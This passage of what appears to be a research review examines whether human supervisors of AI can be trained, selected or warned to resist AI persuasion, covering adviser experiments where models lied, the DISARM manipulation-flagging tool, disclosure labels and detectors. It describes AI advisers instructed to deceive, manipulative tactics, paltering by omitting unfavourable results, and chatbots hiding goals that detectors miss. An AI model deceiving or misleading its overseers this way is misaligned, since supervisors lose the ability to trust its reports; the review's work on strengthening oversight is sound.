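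Researchers can test workplace training with phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful links. Reinheimer and colleagues (2020) trained employees of a German public office to tell phishing emails from legitimate ones. Four months later, the employees were still better at this than before the training, but after six months they no longer were. In a larger experiment, Ho and colleagues (2025) sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a US healthcare organisation over eight months. Employees who were trained after falling for one failed later tests only about 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained employees. Most spent very little time on the training material.

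The German employees knew they were taking a test, while the American ones were doing their jobs. A course for supervisors could likewise produce good scores in the classroom but almost no change at work.

### Acting out a model's training

People might resist AI persuasion better if they understood how AI systems learn to persuade. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested this with LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play a language model in training. They predict the next word of a text, imitate sample answers and choose the response a reward model would prefer, while a score shows how well they are doing. Some examples deal with persuasion, including how a model uses emotional appeals and personal details.

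The researchers randomly assigned 274 people to this tutorial or to a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to an AI agent. One version asked for donations to Save the Children, another asked for money without naming a particular cause, and a third recommended hotels and labeled some of them "featured". The payments were simulated, and the participants knew this.

The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after LLMimic, though the margin of error runs from 1% to 66%. A reduction in odds is smaller when expressed as a share of people. If an agent would otherwise persuade 50% of people, 42% lower odds means it persuades 37%.

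Persuasion fell in the two legitimate scenarios as well as the malicious one. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to build general resistance. Suppose people would otherwise agree to 80% of legitimate requests and 50% of malicious ones. Lowering the odds by 42% in both cases reduces these shares to 70% and 37%. The value of d' hardly changes (0.84 before and 0.86 after), so people have become stricter but not better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

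Some results hint that the tutorial helped people tell the malicious agent from the others. Among people who gave money, those who had done the tutorial gave more on average to the charity than the others ($72 against $63) and less to the malicious agent ($43 against $61). They also rated the hotel agent as more truthful. But few people gave money to the malicious agent, so these averages may be unreliable. The tutorial also raised people's scores on a questionnaire about AI knowledge, but those scores didn't predict who resisted, so it is unclear why the tutorial worked.

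None of the scenarios had an established correct answer. A donation to Save the Children may be a good or bad choice depending on the person, and a featured hotel may be suitable.

### Learning which adviser to trust

Feedback on answers also gives people information about the adviser. Jones and colleagues studied this in their question-answering experiments, in which each participant had five conversations with an adviser. In the first four, the adviser's assigned answer was always right, always wrong, or right half the time. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the participant's own answer. Participants were told in the instructions that the adviser might not always be correct.

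The experiments differed in whether people learned the correct answer after each conversation and in how sure they were of their own answer to the last question. In the first two, they felt unsure. In the third, the last question was one they had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%, so the adviser always defended a false claim. In the fourth, people were about 90% confident and were right half of the time.

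| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Persuaded at the end, if the adviser had always been right | If right half of the time | If always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5, unsure participants | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5, unsure participants | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, participants confident and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, participants confident and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
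| 4: GPT-5, confident participants | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: People, confident participants | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

Without feedback, people did not learn to distrust an adviser that was always wrong. In the third experiment, which randomly assigned 420 students to conditions, this adviser persuaded 48% of them to abandon a correct answer they had been nearly certain of. The figure for the always-right adviser was 38%, and the difference could be due to chance. With feedback, reliance on the two advisers differed sharply.

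Feedback reduced the share of people whom the always-wrong adviser misled from 48% to 21%, but raised the share whom the always-right adviser misled from 38% to 67%. That 67% gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Trusting an adviser with a perfect record is sensible because, in ordinary use, its next claim would probably be true. But feedback only taught people how often the adviser was right. It did not teach them to recognise when it was wrong. The same kind of trust misled the politician whose AI adviser had been right hundreds of times before it lied.

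Some people still trusted an adviser after it made four errors in a row. In the first experiment, participants gave the always-wrong adviser an average reliability rating of 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% accepted its answer in the last conversation. They also couldn't tell why it was wrong, and considered honest mistakes about as likely as deliberate deception. A supervisor who mistakes deception for an honest error might correct one answer and keep using the system.

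People seem to trust an AI adviser before it has built a good record. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI and lose it only when they get clear evidence of errors.

Both conversation and reputation affected whether people were persuaded. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line hint stating the adviser's answer. In the last round, hints persuaded 17% of people and conversations persuaded 42%. Feedback also affected trust in hints, so people can learn that a source is reliable without any rapport or argument.

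### When true claims had an advantage

People who felt unsure showed no truth advantage in the last conversation, with or without feedback. In the first experiment, they accepted 76% of true claims and 82% of false ones, a difference that could be due to chance. To get a clearer answer, Jones and colleagues combined the first and last conversations from all four experiments, in which people could not use an adviser's record to tell whether its current claim was true. AI advisers succeeded 81% of the time with true claims and 71% with false ones, a truth advantage of 10 percentage points.

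The advantage grew with people's initial confidence, from about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence to 17 points at 90%. Confidence mainly protected people who were right. Over that range, an adviser's predicted success against them fell from 82% to 60%, while its predicted success against people who were wrong fell only from 83% to 77%. People with a correct answer may have had sound reasons for it, which a false argument would have to overcome.

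Making people more confident would be a poor form of training, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Teaching people the subject seems more promising, although those who considered themselves knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting persuasion in these experiments.

The truth advantage also disappeared when people saw only hints, so something in the conversation must have helped them. The AI abandoned its position in 8% of conversations about false claims, but in only one of 1,467 about true claims. When the researchers removed these cases, the overall truth advantage shrank to just below statistical significance, but the link with confidence remained. Advisers also used mathematics and general principles more often when defending true answers, which may have given people something they could check.

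Even when people resisted false claims, they didn't trust the adviser less. In the early conversations of the third experiment, people without feedback accepted 81% of the true claims they had first disagreed with but only 48% of the false ones. Yet in the last conversation, they were no warier of the adviser that had made false claims all along. They may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

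The researchers also found that an AI adviser's odds of success were about 2.5 times as high when it flattered the participant in its first message, even after accounting for what the participant had written. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so this doesn't prove that it works. Outright falsehoods were much more common than paltering, and only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained paltering without them. The advisers had permission to lie, so these conversations offer little practice against a persuader that misleads using only true statements.

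### Human advisers

In the fourth experiment, some of the 386 participants played the adviser. Across all five conversations, GPT-5 got people to choose its answer 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. A perfect record raised GPT-5's success in the last conversation from 55% to 90%, but made little difference for human advisers. Their explanations may have undermined their record. Even when defending a true answer, human advisers made false claims (for example, that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall) in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

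Human advisers had a larger truth advantage than GPT-5. In the last conversation, they succeeded with 65% of true claims and 33% of false ones, a gap of 32 points. GPT-5 succeeded with 78% and 63%, a gap of 15 points. The difference between the gaps could be due to chance, but it fits the concern that stronger persuaders depend less on being right. If so, habits that work with human colleagues might protect people less from AI systems.

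The human results also show that advisers can argue successfully for a true claim without sincerely believing it. Human advisers succeeded about equally often with true claims they had originally got wrong (57%) and those they had got right (55%). They did worst with false claims they believed to be false, possibly because people find it hard to argue convincingly for something they don't believe. There is no reason to expect an AI system to have the same difficulty.

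These experiments involved five short conversations in a single session, with no reward for accuracy. People who use an AI system for months might learn more about its weaknesses, or might stop paying attention.

### Rare falsehoods

Laboratory training usually includes a large share of false claims, but a supervisor may see very few at work, and people can miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening baggage. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%.

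In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that making targets rare mostly changed people's threshold for reporting one, not their ability to see it. After hundreds of pictures without a target, people become quick to answer that nothing is there. Scepticism learned in a training course could wear off in the same way once nearly every claim at work turns out to be true.

The researchers partly remedied this by giving people short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback. Afterwards, people missed fewer targets even when targets were rare again. Airports use a related method called threat image projection. The software occasionally adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener after their decision that it was a test. Screeners therefore see threats regularly, get immediate feedback, and can't assume the next bag is harmless.

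An organisation could insert false claims into a supervisor's work in much the same way. This would keep the supervisor's threshold from drifting, but it wouldn't by itself make them better at telling true claims from false ones. The comparison with baggage is also imperfect, because guns look similar from one bag to the next, while a false claim about software may have nothing in common with the previous one.

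### Designing training for supervisors

A course for supervisors should contain true and false claims from their own field, argued by the same AI system with the same instruction to persuade. If only the false claims came with forceful arguments, trainees would learn to reject forceful arguments. If the AI disagreed with them only when it was wrong, they would learn to ignore disagreement. The claims should also be hard to judge, as in experiments on the truth advantage.

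Trainees would need to learn the right answer soon after each verdict, along with an explanation of where the false argument failed or how they could have confirmed the true one. Komissarov argues that being fooled by an AI teaches people more than being told that it makes mistakes, but his only evidence is informal observation from his own courses. It would make sense to include paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, since trainees who practise only on invented facts may learn to check each statement and never ask what is missing.

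The results on trust also suggest that some of the false claims should come from an adviser that has been right many times in a row, so that trainees practise checking arguments from a source they have good reason to trust. Telling them only how reliable the adviser is on average could make them more vulnerable to its rare deceptions, as the feedback in Jones and colleagues' third experiment did.

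The developer would also have to test whether the course works. Seabrooke and colleagues recommend a comparison group that sees the same material without the instruction. Both groups should then judge new claims from an AI system they haven't used before, ideally during normal work and again some months later. A single test on the last day of the course wouldn't show whether the effect lasts, and the phishing training had worn off after six months.

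Such a trial has to be fairly large. Suppose that untrained supervisors accept about 80% of true claims and 75% of false ones, and that the course increases the truth advantage by 5 percentage points. The developer would need about 8,800 judgements, or 88 from each of 100 supervisors, for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Detecting a gain of 20 points with the same probability would take about 550 judgements. A company with a few dozen supervisors could therefore detect a large benefit but would struggle to distinguish a small benefit from none.

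After the course, test claims inserted into supervisors' work could maintain the skill and show whether it lasts. About half should be true claims that look suspicious, because using only false ones would reward supervisors for rejecting whatever seems unusual. The organisation must reveal each test before anyone acts on the verdict, so that a test claim such as a false safety report never leads to a real decision. The tests must also look like ordinary work, because supervisors who can recognise them may be careful only when they suspect a test.

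If a supervisor reviews 200 pieces of work a week and one in 50 is a test, they will see four tests a week, two of them false. After ten weeks, they will have judged 20 false test claims. If they missed six, their measured miss rate would be 30%, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Twenty claims are enough to identify someone who accepts nearly everything, but not to tell a good supervisor from an average one.

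## Can resistant supervisors be selected?

An organisation could also look for people who already judge well instead of training everyone. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) propose studying whether researchers can find, train or assemble "superjudges". They suggest that debate between AI systems amplifies the judge's strengths and weaknesses. It would lead judges who give up a bias once someone points it out to better verdicts, but judges who enjoy having a bias confirmed would reward debaters for confirming it. Debate might therefore work only with judges above some threshold of ability, so the choice of judges could matter a great deal. Irving and Askell call this threshold an intuition, and acknowledge that it could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall short.

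Davidson's *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* mentions that trials in which an AI argues for true and false claims might show that some judges detect manipulation better than others. A developer that already ran these trials with its own supervisors could look for the better judges simply by keeping each person's score.

### Who moves least

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, pooled their four conspiracy experiments to see who was easiest to persuade. They used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches many characteristics for those that predict a larger effect. They estimated each person's swing, which is how far their belief would rise if the AI argued for a theory plus how far it would fall if the AI argued against it. The estimated swing was 39.1 points in the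 most movable quarter of participants and 17.5 in the least movable, so even the most resistant quarter moved by almost 9 points in each direction on average. Part of the gap may reflect the theory or the AI model rather than the person, since the forest's inputs included both.

The strongest personal predictors of the swing were trust in AI (5.4 points larger per standard deviation) and AI use (4.2 points smaller per standard deviation). More education predicted a slightly smaller swing (1.6 points). Politics, religiosity, race and age had no reliable effect.

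A small swing can come from good judgement or from stubbornness. Suppose one person's belief in a false theory rises by 9 points when the AI argues for it and falls by 9 when the AI argues against it. Another person's belief stays the same in the first case and falls by 18 in the second. Both have a swing of 18 points, but only the second person resists the false argument and accepts the true one. Someone who ignores every argument has a swing of zero, so selecting for small swings would favour that person most.

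An organisation that hired for a low swing could mistake responsiveness to the truth for a weakness. Women were somewhat more movable than men, mainly when the AI argued against a theory. An automated fact-checker classified 91% of the theories as false, so most of that extra movement was towards the truth. Distrust of AI looks more like stubbornness than an ability to tell true claims from false ones, because people who trusted AI moved further in both directions. It is unclear which of these explanations applies to education and frequent AI use.

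In their first three question-answering experiments, Jones and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. Of its ten parts, need for cognition, a disposition to engage in effortful thinking, was most clearly linked to resistance. The adviser's success rate fell by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in this trait. The top-scoring sixth of people score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, on average, so an adviser that persuades 75% of all people would still persuade about 69% of this group.

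This analysis adjusted for whether the claim was true, but didn't test whether people with a high need for cognition resist false claims more than true ones. People who like to think hard may check arguments more carefully, but they may also be better at finding reasons to keep their initial answer. The trait would be of much use in a supervisor only if it mainly reflected careful checking.

### The dispute over lie detectors

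Selection works only if people who judge well today will also judge well next month. Psychologists who study lie detection have argued for years over whether anyone is consistently good at it.

On average, people are poor at telling lies from truths. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) pooled research on 24,483 people who judged lies and truths without special aids or training. They were right 54% of the time, believing 61% of the true statements and 53% of the lies.

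A few people could still be excellent judges despite an average like this. The psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman reported finding 29 such people, whom they called wizards, and the number later grew to 50. To qualify, a person had to score at least 80% on at least two of three tests on which most people scored close to 50%. Charles Bond and his colleague Uysal replied that chance could explain the original 29.

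Suppose each test has ten statements and everyone guesses. Each person has a 5.5% chance of getting eight or more right on one test, and about a 0.9% chance of doing so on at least two of three tests. Among 10,000 people with no ability, about 86 would qualify as wizards.

O'Sullivan's best evidence against this explanation is that wizards were more common in some groups than in others. She found none among college students, although researchers had tested thousands. At the rate in the example above, luck should produce about 26 wizards among 3,000 students, so finding none is hard to explain by chance if the students had the same opportunity to take all three tests.

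A retest settles the matter more directly. In *Deception Detection Expertise* (2008), Gary Bond tested students and law enforcement personnel on videotaped statements by paroled felons and identified two apparent experts, both correctional officers. They were over 80% accurate in the first assessment and remained highly accurate in a second. This suggests that expert lie detectors exist but are rare. It is weaker evidence that they would make good supervisors, because skill at reading faces and voices doesn't help with an AI's written report.

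In 2008, Charles Bond and DePaulo moved from studying people's average accuracy at detecting lies to studying how much individuals differ. Science News' *Lie defectives* reported their conclusion that virtually everyone, including people experienced in dealing with deceivers, detects lies about as well as chance would predict. After removing the effect of luck, they estimated that the standard deviation of real ability was less than one percentage point. People differed more in how readily they believed others, so a selection test made up mostly of lies would mainly pick out suspicious people.

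*Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* re-examined Bond and DePaulo's view that some people are much easier to read than others. It used more than 45,000 judgements and several messages from each speaker, and did not find that accuracy depended on who was speaking. The individual message is therefore a likelier explanation for differences in accuracy. If the same is true of AI arguments, a supervisor's score on a short test will depend heavily on which arguments it includes.

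### Forecasters who stay good

Forecasting gives a more hopeful comparison. In Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, some amateurs predicted world events much better than their peers and many professionals. Irving and Askell emphasise that these "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years, whereas people who had merely been lucky would have fallen back towards the average. Their skill could be traced to particular methods and habits of thought, and it improved with practice and teamwork.

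The difference between the two fields probably comes from their tasks. A viewer judging a stranger on video has few reliable clues and can't look anything up. A forecaster can search for evidence, weigh it and revise an estimate, so skill can make more difference. An engineer who can run tests on AI-written code is more like the forecaster, while a crowd worker with two minutes to rate an answer is more like the viewer. But forecasters don't usually face an opponent who adapts its arguments to them, so nobody knows how much of their advantage they would keep against a skilled AI persuader.

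### How long a selection test must be

Suppose an organisation tests candidates on hard claims, half of them true and half false, with an AI arguing for each one. Suppose also that the candidates' real accuracy averages 65%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On a test of 40 claims, luck alone would vary each candidate's score with a standard deviation of about 7.5 points, so it would affect the ranking more than ability would.

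The best-scoring tenth will average about 81% on this test, but only about 70% when they judge 40 new claims. Their lead over the other candidates, who average roughly 65%, will shrink from about 16 points to 5. Their ability will be the same, but they were selected partly because they were lucky on the first test, and that luck won't carry over to the new claims.

With n claims in the test, the share of the lead that survives a retest is

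n / (n + 90)

The 90 is the variance that luck adds on a single claim (about 2,250 in squared percentage points) divided by the variance of real ability (25).

| Claims judged by each candidate | Top tenth's average on the test | Their average on a retest | Share of their lead that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 81% | 70% | 31% |
| 90 | 77% | 71% | 50% |
| 360 | 75% | 73% | 80% |
| 810 | 74% | 73% | 90% |

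Even a perfect test would select a group averaging only about 74%, because no candidates are much better than that. The short test already achieves more than half of the possible gain. Its main fault is making the chosen supervisors look far better than they are, and an organisation that believed the 81% figure might give them work they can't safely judge.

At five minutes a claim, testing a candidate on 360 claims takes 30 hours. Giving 100 candidates 40 claims each, and then giving the best 20 another 320, would take 10,400 judgements, compared with 36,000 if every candidate took the full test. The second score, on fresh claims, would also be a much less biased estimate of their ability. Relying on test claims hidden in normal work would be too slow, since a supervisor who meets four a week would need 90 weeks to judge 360.

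All of this assumes that people really differ by 5 points. If they differed by only one point, as in lie detection, top scorers on a 40-claim test would keep less than 2% of their lead, and even a perfect test would raise accuracy by less than 2 points. A developer should therefore retest a first group of candidates before building a hiring process around their scores.

Suitable claims, which are hard but have settled answers, may also be scarce. Irving and Askell note that collecting good questions was much of the work in forecasting research. They would like filters that don't need an answer key, such as comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges or of people who had more time. Filtering by agreement with other judges is risky, because if most of them fall for confident prose, the filter will reject the few who don't.

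Selectors could also test candidates on questions without known answers, choosing at random which side the AI defends. A judge who accepts 90% of the assigned positions is too easily persuaded. But a perfect judge would accept about half of them, and so would a judge who ignored the arguments. The test can therefore rule out some bad candidates but can't identify good ones.

Irving and Askell also warn that a filter can bias the choice of judges. If a test of factual judgement favours people with university degrees, using it to choose raters for questions about values would give graduates' values extra weight.

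### Does it help to know the subject?

Experts can notice a missing fact, which is the main defence against paltering, and choosing them may seem simpler than testing for a general talent. But Irving and Askell point out that knowing a subject may be quite different from being good at judging debates about it. There is evidence that expertise reduces bias, though expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

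Jones and colleagues' participants were no harder to persuade on subjects they said they knew, although they answered more accurately on those subjects beforehand. Only 3% of these self-ratings of knowledge were "advanced", so the result may not apply to specialists.

Supervisors clearly need some knowledge. In an informal debate that Irving and Askell describe, two people who knew theoretical computer science argued before a layperson, and one of them was lying. The layperson misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding, so never corrected it, though it would have been easy to correct. In the next debate, on quantum computing, the organisers let the judge ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest side. Two debates prove little, but skill at weighing arguments doesn't help a judge who has misunderstood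 the question.

Irving and Askell consider it essential that judging ability carries over from one subject to another, since supervisors will meet questions that no test covered. They think the ability to evaluate arguments might carry over even where knowledge doesn't. The conspiracy experiments give a reason for caution, because the average swing ranged from 18.3 points for theories about Area 51 to 38.7 for the theory that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job. That range is almost as wide as the gap between the most and least movable quarters of participants. An organisation could test candidates in two unrelated subjects and see whether the same people score highest in both.

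### Panels of judges

If no individual supervisor is good enough, a panel might be. Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about voting, states that when judges err independently and each is right more than half of the time, a majority vote is more accurate than any one of them. If each judge is right 60% of the time, a panel of 11 reaches the right verdict 75% of the time and a panel of 101 reaches it 98% of the time. But voting reduces accuracy when each judge is right less than half of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the panel of 11 is right 25% of the time.

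A persuasion technique that works on nearly everyone produces that reversal. Suppose the judges are right 70% of the time on four-fifths of claims, but only 20% of the time on the remaining fifth, where the persuader uses such a technique. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall, and the panel of 11 reaches 74%, almost as good as before. But a panel of any size can never do much better than 80%, because larger panels do worse on the claims where the persuader uses the technique. On those claims, the panel of 11 is right only about 1% of the time, compared with 20% for a single judge.

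The level of agreement among the judges would not reveal these errors either. On the claims where the technique is used, 80% of the judges agree on the wrong verdict, while on the other claims only 70% agree on the right one. Training a persuader on the panel's votes would also increase the share of claims where the technique is used, which is currently one fifth.

Panels therefore need members with different weaknesses. Suppose a persuader uses three techniques equally often, and each of three judges falls for only one of them. If all three fall for the same technique, the panel's majority vote is wrong on a third of the false claims. If each falls for a different one, two judges always reject the false claim and the panel is never wrong. The individual scores are the same in both cases, so an organisation that ranks candidates by score alone can't tell these panels apart. It would have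 to record which techniques fooled each person, and might do better to choose someone whose mistakes are different over the next-highest scorer.

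## Do warnings during a conversation protect people?

Even a well-chosen and well-trained supervisor may miss a persuasion technique during a long conversation. A tool that monitors the conversation could point out the technique as it happens. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built such a tool and tested it on 488 Americans who were asking an AI for advice (*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*).

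### The DISARM experiment

Participants first rated how true they thought eight statements were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The statements covered subjects such as overwork and trusting companies with personal data. Participants then chose a question to discuss from the topics where they were least convinced and least sure. The adviser, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful belief on that topic. Before each reply, it planned which of 17 manipulative tactics to use, if any, and which of five hidden incentives to serve. Each participant sent it seven to ten messages; 250 used an ordinary chat window and 238 used DISARM.

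The DISARM tool did nothing during the first three replies, then showed a notice in the middle of the screen. The notice warned that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social). DISARM also tagged earlier replies, so people could see that the manipulation had begun while the conversation still seemed ordinary. After a short tutorial, it stayed in the background and tagged each new manipulative reply. People who opened a tagged reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, a sentence on how it might be affecting them, and the hidden incentive behind it. A summary showed how many replies had used a tactic and what a better assistant would have done.

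Without DISARM, people's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the adviser's aim. With it, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. On a seven-point scale, trust in the adviser's intentions was 5.0 without DISARM and 3.5 with it, and willingness to act on the adviser's recommendations was 4.2 without it and 3.2 with it.

DISARM gave no instructions on how to respond, and few people confronted the adviser. People with DISARM carried on with the conversation in about 41% of their messages. They disputed the adviser's arguments in 28% and tried to redirect it in 24%, for instance by asking for alternatives. They challenged its motives in fewer than 5% and asked for sources or proof in about 1%. People who more often carried on without resistance also moved further towards the adviser's aim, although they may have been easier to persuade in the first place.

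### What the flags were based on

Every participant talked to the manipulative adviser and none to an honest one, so the experiment can't show whether DISARM helped people tell manipulative advice from honest advice or just made them distrust advice in general. Suppose an honest adviser would normally move people 15 points towards a true belief. If DISARM left that shift at 14 points, it would be an excellent tool for supervisors, but if it cut the shift to 3, it would only have made people harder to persuade.

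The DISARM group may have come to distrust AI more widely, but the evidence is slight. By the end of the study, after everyone had learned about the manipulation, agreement that AI assistants in general have users' best interests in mind had fallen by 0.43 points in the DISARM group and 0.06 points in the other group. The groups did not differ significantly on three other questions about AI in general.

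The flags also relied on information a supervisor wouldn't have. Smith and colleagues wanted to test the warnings separately from the accuracy of any detector, so DISARM took each tactic and incentive from the adviser's own plan. Its warnings could therefore reveal the adviser's hidden aim.

The researchers had tried using a language model to identify the tactics and incentives from the text of 100 replies. Its labels barely matched those of two researchers, with agreement of 0.01 to 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those two agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49), so the correct flag is often unclear. None of the 12 people who tried an early version of DISARM rejected a flag outright, but that is weak evidence that the flags are accurate.

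A test with an honest adviser would also need a realistic detector, because a detector with perfect access to the adviser's plan would raise no flags if the adviser planned no manipulation. A realistic detector would raise some false alarms and would also flag true claims when the adviser defended them with flattery or urgency. The experiment would have to measure how much good advice people rejected after these flags.

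### Revealing the persuader's aim

People in the DISARM group learned about both the tactics and the hidden aim, and learning the aim may have mattered more. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,035 people's conversations with AI and found that the manipulative tactics that existing methods identify don't track how far beliefs move. Language models predicted the size of the change only moderately well, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5.

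In a more direct test, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy using facts and evidence. One group saw no label and moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position. A second group saw a prominent notice that they were talking to an AI, of the kind EU law has required since August 2026, and moved 13.1 points. The notice gave people little new information, because at least 98% of every group knew they were talking to an AI.

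A third group saw the same notice and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would defend and the order to hide its goal. They moved only 6.3 points. They reported arguing back more in their minds and stayed in the conversation slightly longer, so they hadn't simply stopped listening.

Again, nobody talked to a neutral adviser. The disclosure was estimated to reduce persuasion on all 60 policies. The chatbot is unlikely to have had a weak case for every policy, so people probably discounted good arguments along with bad ones. Some discount is reasonable, since people who know a speaker is an advocate should expect to hear facts that favor one side.

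Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that this kind of disclosure depends on what the organisation behind the chatbot reports. Supervisors face a harder problem if an AI system has picked up an unwanted aim in training, because the aim won't appear in its instructions and the developer may not know about it.

### Labels and general warnings

Simpler labels often don't make messages less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a policy. They told some people that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between the groups, although nearly everyone who was told that an AI had written the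 message believed it. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, so a label that made people ignore them would have made people ignore accurate information.

Earlier evidence was more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. But people's ratings of persuasiveness are a poor guide to changes in their beliefs. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), people rated a chatbot less persuasive after a disclosure, but their attitudes moved about as much as before. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so the lower ratings might also be due to the passage of time.

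Warning people that an AI is biased can fail too. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty with an autocomplete tool that favoured one side. Their views moved towards that side, and warning them about the tool's bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the change. Williams-Ceci now wonders whether warnings have to appear alongside the biased suggestions (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). DISARM's results are consistent with that idea, but the two studies differ in too many other ways for a comparison to test it.

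Precise labels at the right moment don't always work either. In experiments reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book with the help of a chatbot that promoted a random fifth of the catalogue. Without a warning, 61.2% chose a promoted book. With an advance warning and a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book, 55.5% did, a difference that could be due to chance. However, because the promoted books were selected at random, they were on average as good as the others, so people had less reason to resist than if the advice had been harmful.

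| Experiment | What people learned | Effect without this information | Effect with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot is an AI | 12.6 points | 13.1 points |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot is an AI, and its aim and instructions | 12.6 points | 6.3 points |
| Salvi and colleagues | Which books the chatbot was promoting | 61.2% chose one | 55.5% chose one |
| Smith and colleagues | The adviser's tactics and hidden aim, during the conversation | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |

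None of these experiments compared true claims with false ones. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* comes closer, because it used a classification task with right and wrong answers. In two of its three experiments, people warned about the AI's errors made fewer mistakes and followed fewer of its biased recommendations. In the third, a general warning didn't stop people from following wrong suggestions while they had the AI's help, but it made them less likely to repeat the AI's bias when they later worked alone.

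### How well detectors recognise manipulation

A tool like DISARM would normally have to detect manipulation from the conversation alone. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* measures how well detectors can do this with customer service chatbots. In one example, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The airline has instructed its chatbot to promote the voucher, and the chatbot presents the customer's tight budget as a reason to choose the voucher.

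The hardest task was to distinguish replies that exploited a customer's situation from ordinary sales talk. Half of the test replies were of each kind, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Small language models with special training were right 79% of the time when given only the reply, and up to 83% when also given the customer's message. Large general-purpose models that received only a question about the reply reached about 62%, and smaller ones reached 52% to 53%. Simple programs that used only words and word pairs reached about 63%.

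These results fit those of *Explainable Detection of Implicit Influential Patterns in Conversations via Data Augmentation* (2025), which reports 82.6% accuracy on a different set of manipulative conversations, also with a small, specially trained model. It also found that larger models weren't necessarily better. Lack of special training may also explain why the language model that Smith and colleagues tried did so badly, though it had the harder task of telling many possible tactics apart.

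Accuracy in real use could be lower. The customer service test included only replies on which two AI judges had agreed, which removed many of the ambiguous cases. The trained detectors also missed about 14% to 30% of the exploitative replies to customers who had disclosed a vulnerability, such as distress or lack of money. Sympathetic and exploitative replies may both mention the customer's distress, so they share many words. The detectors also did worse on kinds of vulnerability they had not been trained on.

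When manipulation is rare, even a detector with 83% accuracy will raise mostly false alarms. If 10 out of 1,000 replies are manipulative and the detector correctly classifies 83% of each kind, it will flag about eight of the manipulative replies and 168 of the other 990.

People stop noticing warnings they see too often. Smith and colleagues cite research by Anderson and colleagues (2016) on how the brain gets used to computer security warnings, so they limited DISARM to one compulsory notice and made the later explanations optional. In their early interviews, people had mostly ignored a permanent panel that listed every tactic, and found it overwhelming. But the experiment lasted only one session. A supervisor might see such tags every day for months, and might then stop noticing even perfectly accurate ones.

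### Why checking each claim is not enough

A detector that checks facts instead of looking for manipulative language would miss paltering. Suppose an AI system tests a new program on 20 tasks. The program does better than the old one on five and worse on 15, and the AI reports only the five successes. A fact-checker who repeats those five tests will confirm every statement in the report. A detector needs the full test record as well as the conversation to find the 15 missing results.

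A chatbot's text may reveal little about whether it has a hidden goal. One of the customer service experiments tested whether detectors could identify when a chatbot was promoting an option because of a hidden business goal. The detectors had been trained on chatbots that pursued their goals openly. When a chatbot hid its goal by giving only plain facts, the detectors ranked a reply with a hidden goal above one without it 48% of the time, about the same as guessing.

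Training on other ways of hiding a goal raised this figure to about 80%, so the problem is partly a lack of suitable examples. But such a detector presumably learns how these chatbots tend to write when they are hiding a goal. It still has no access to the facts they leave out, and it might miss a chatbot that writes differently.

### Relying on the detector

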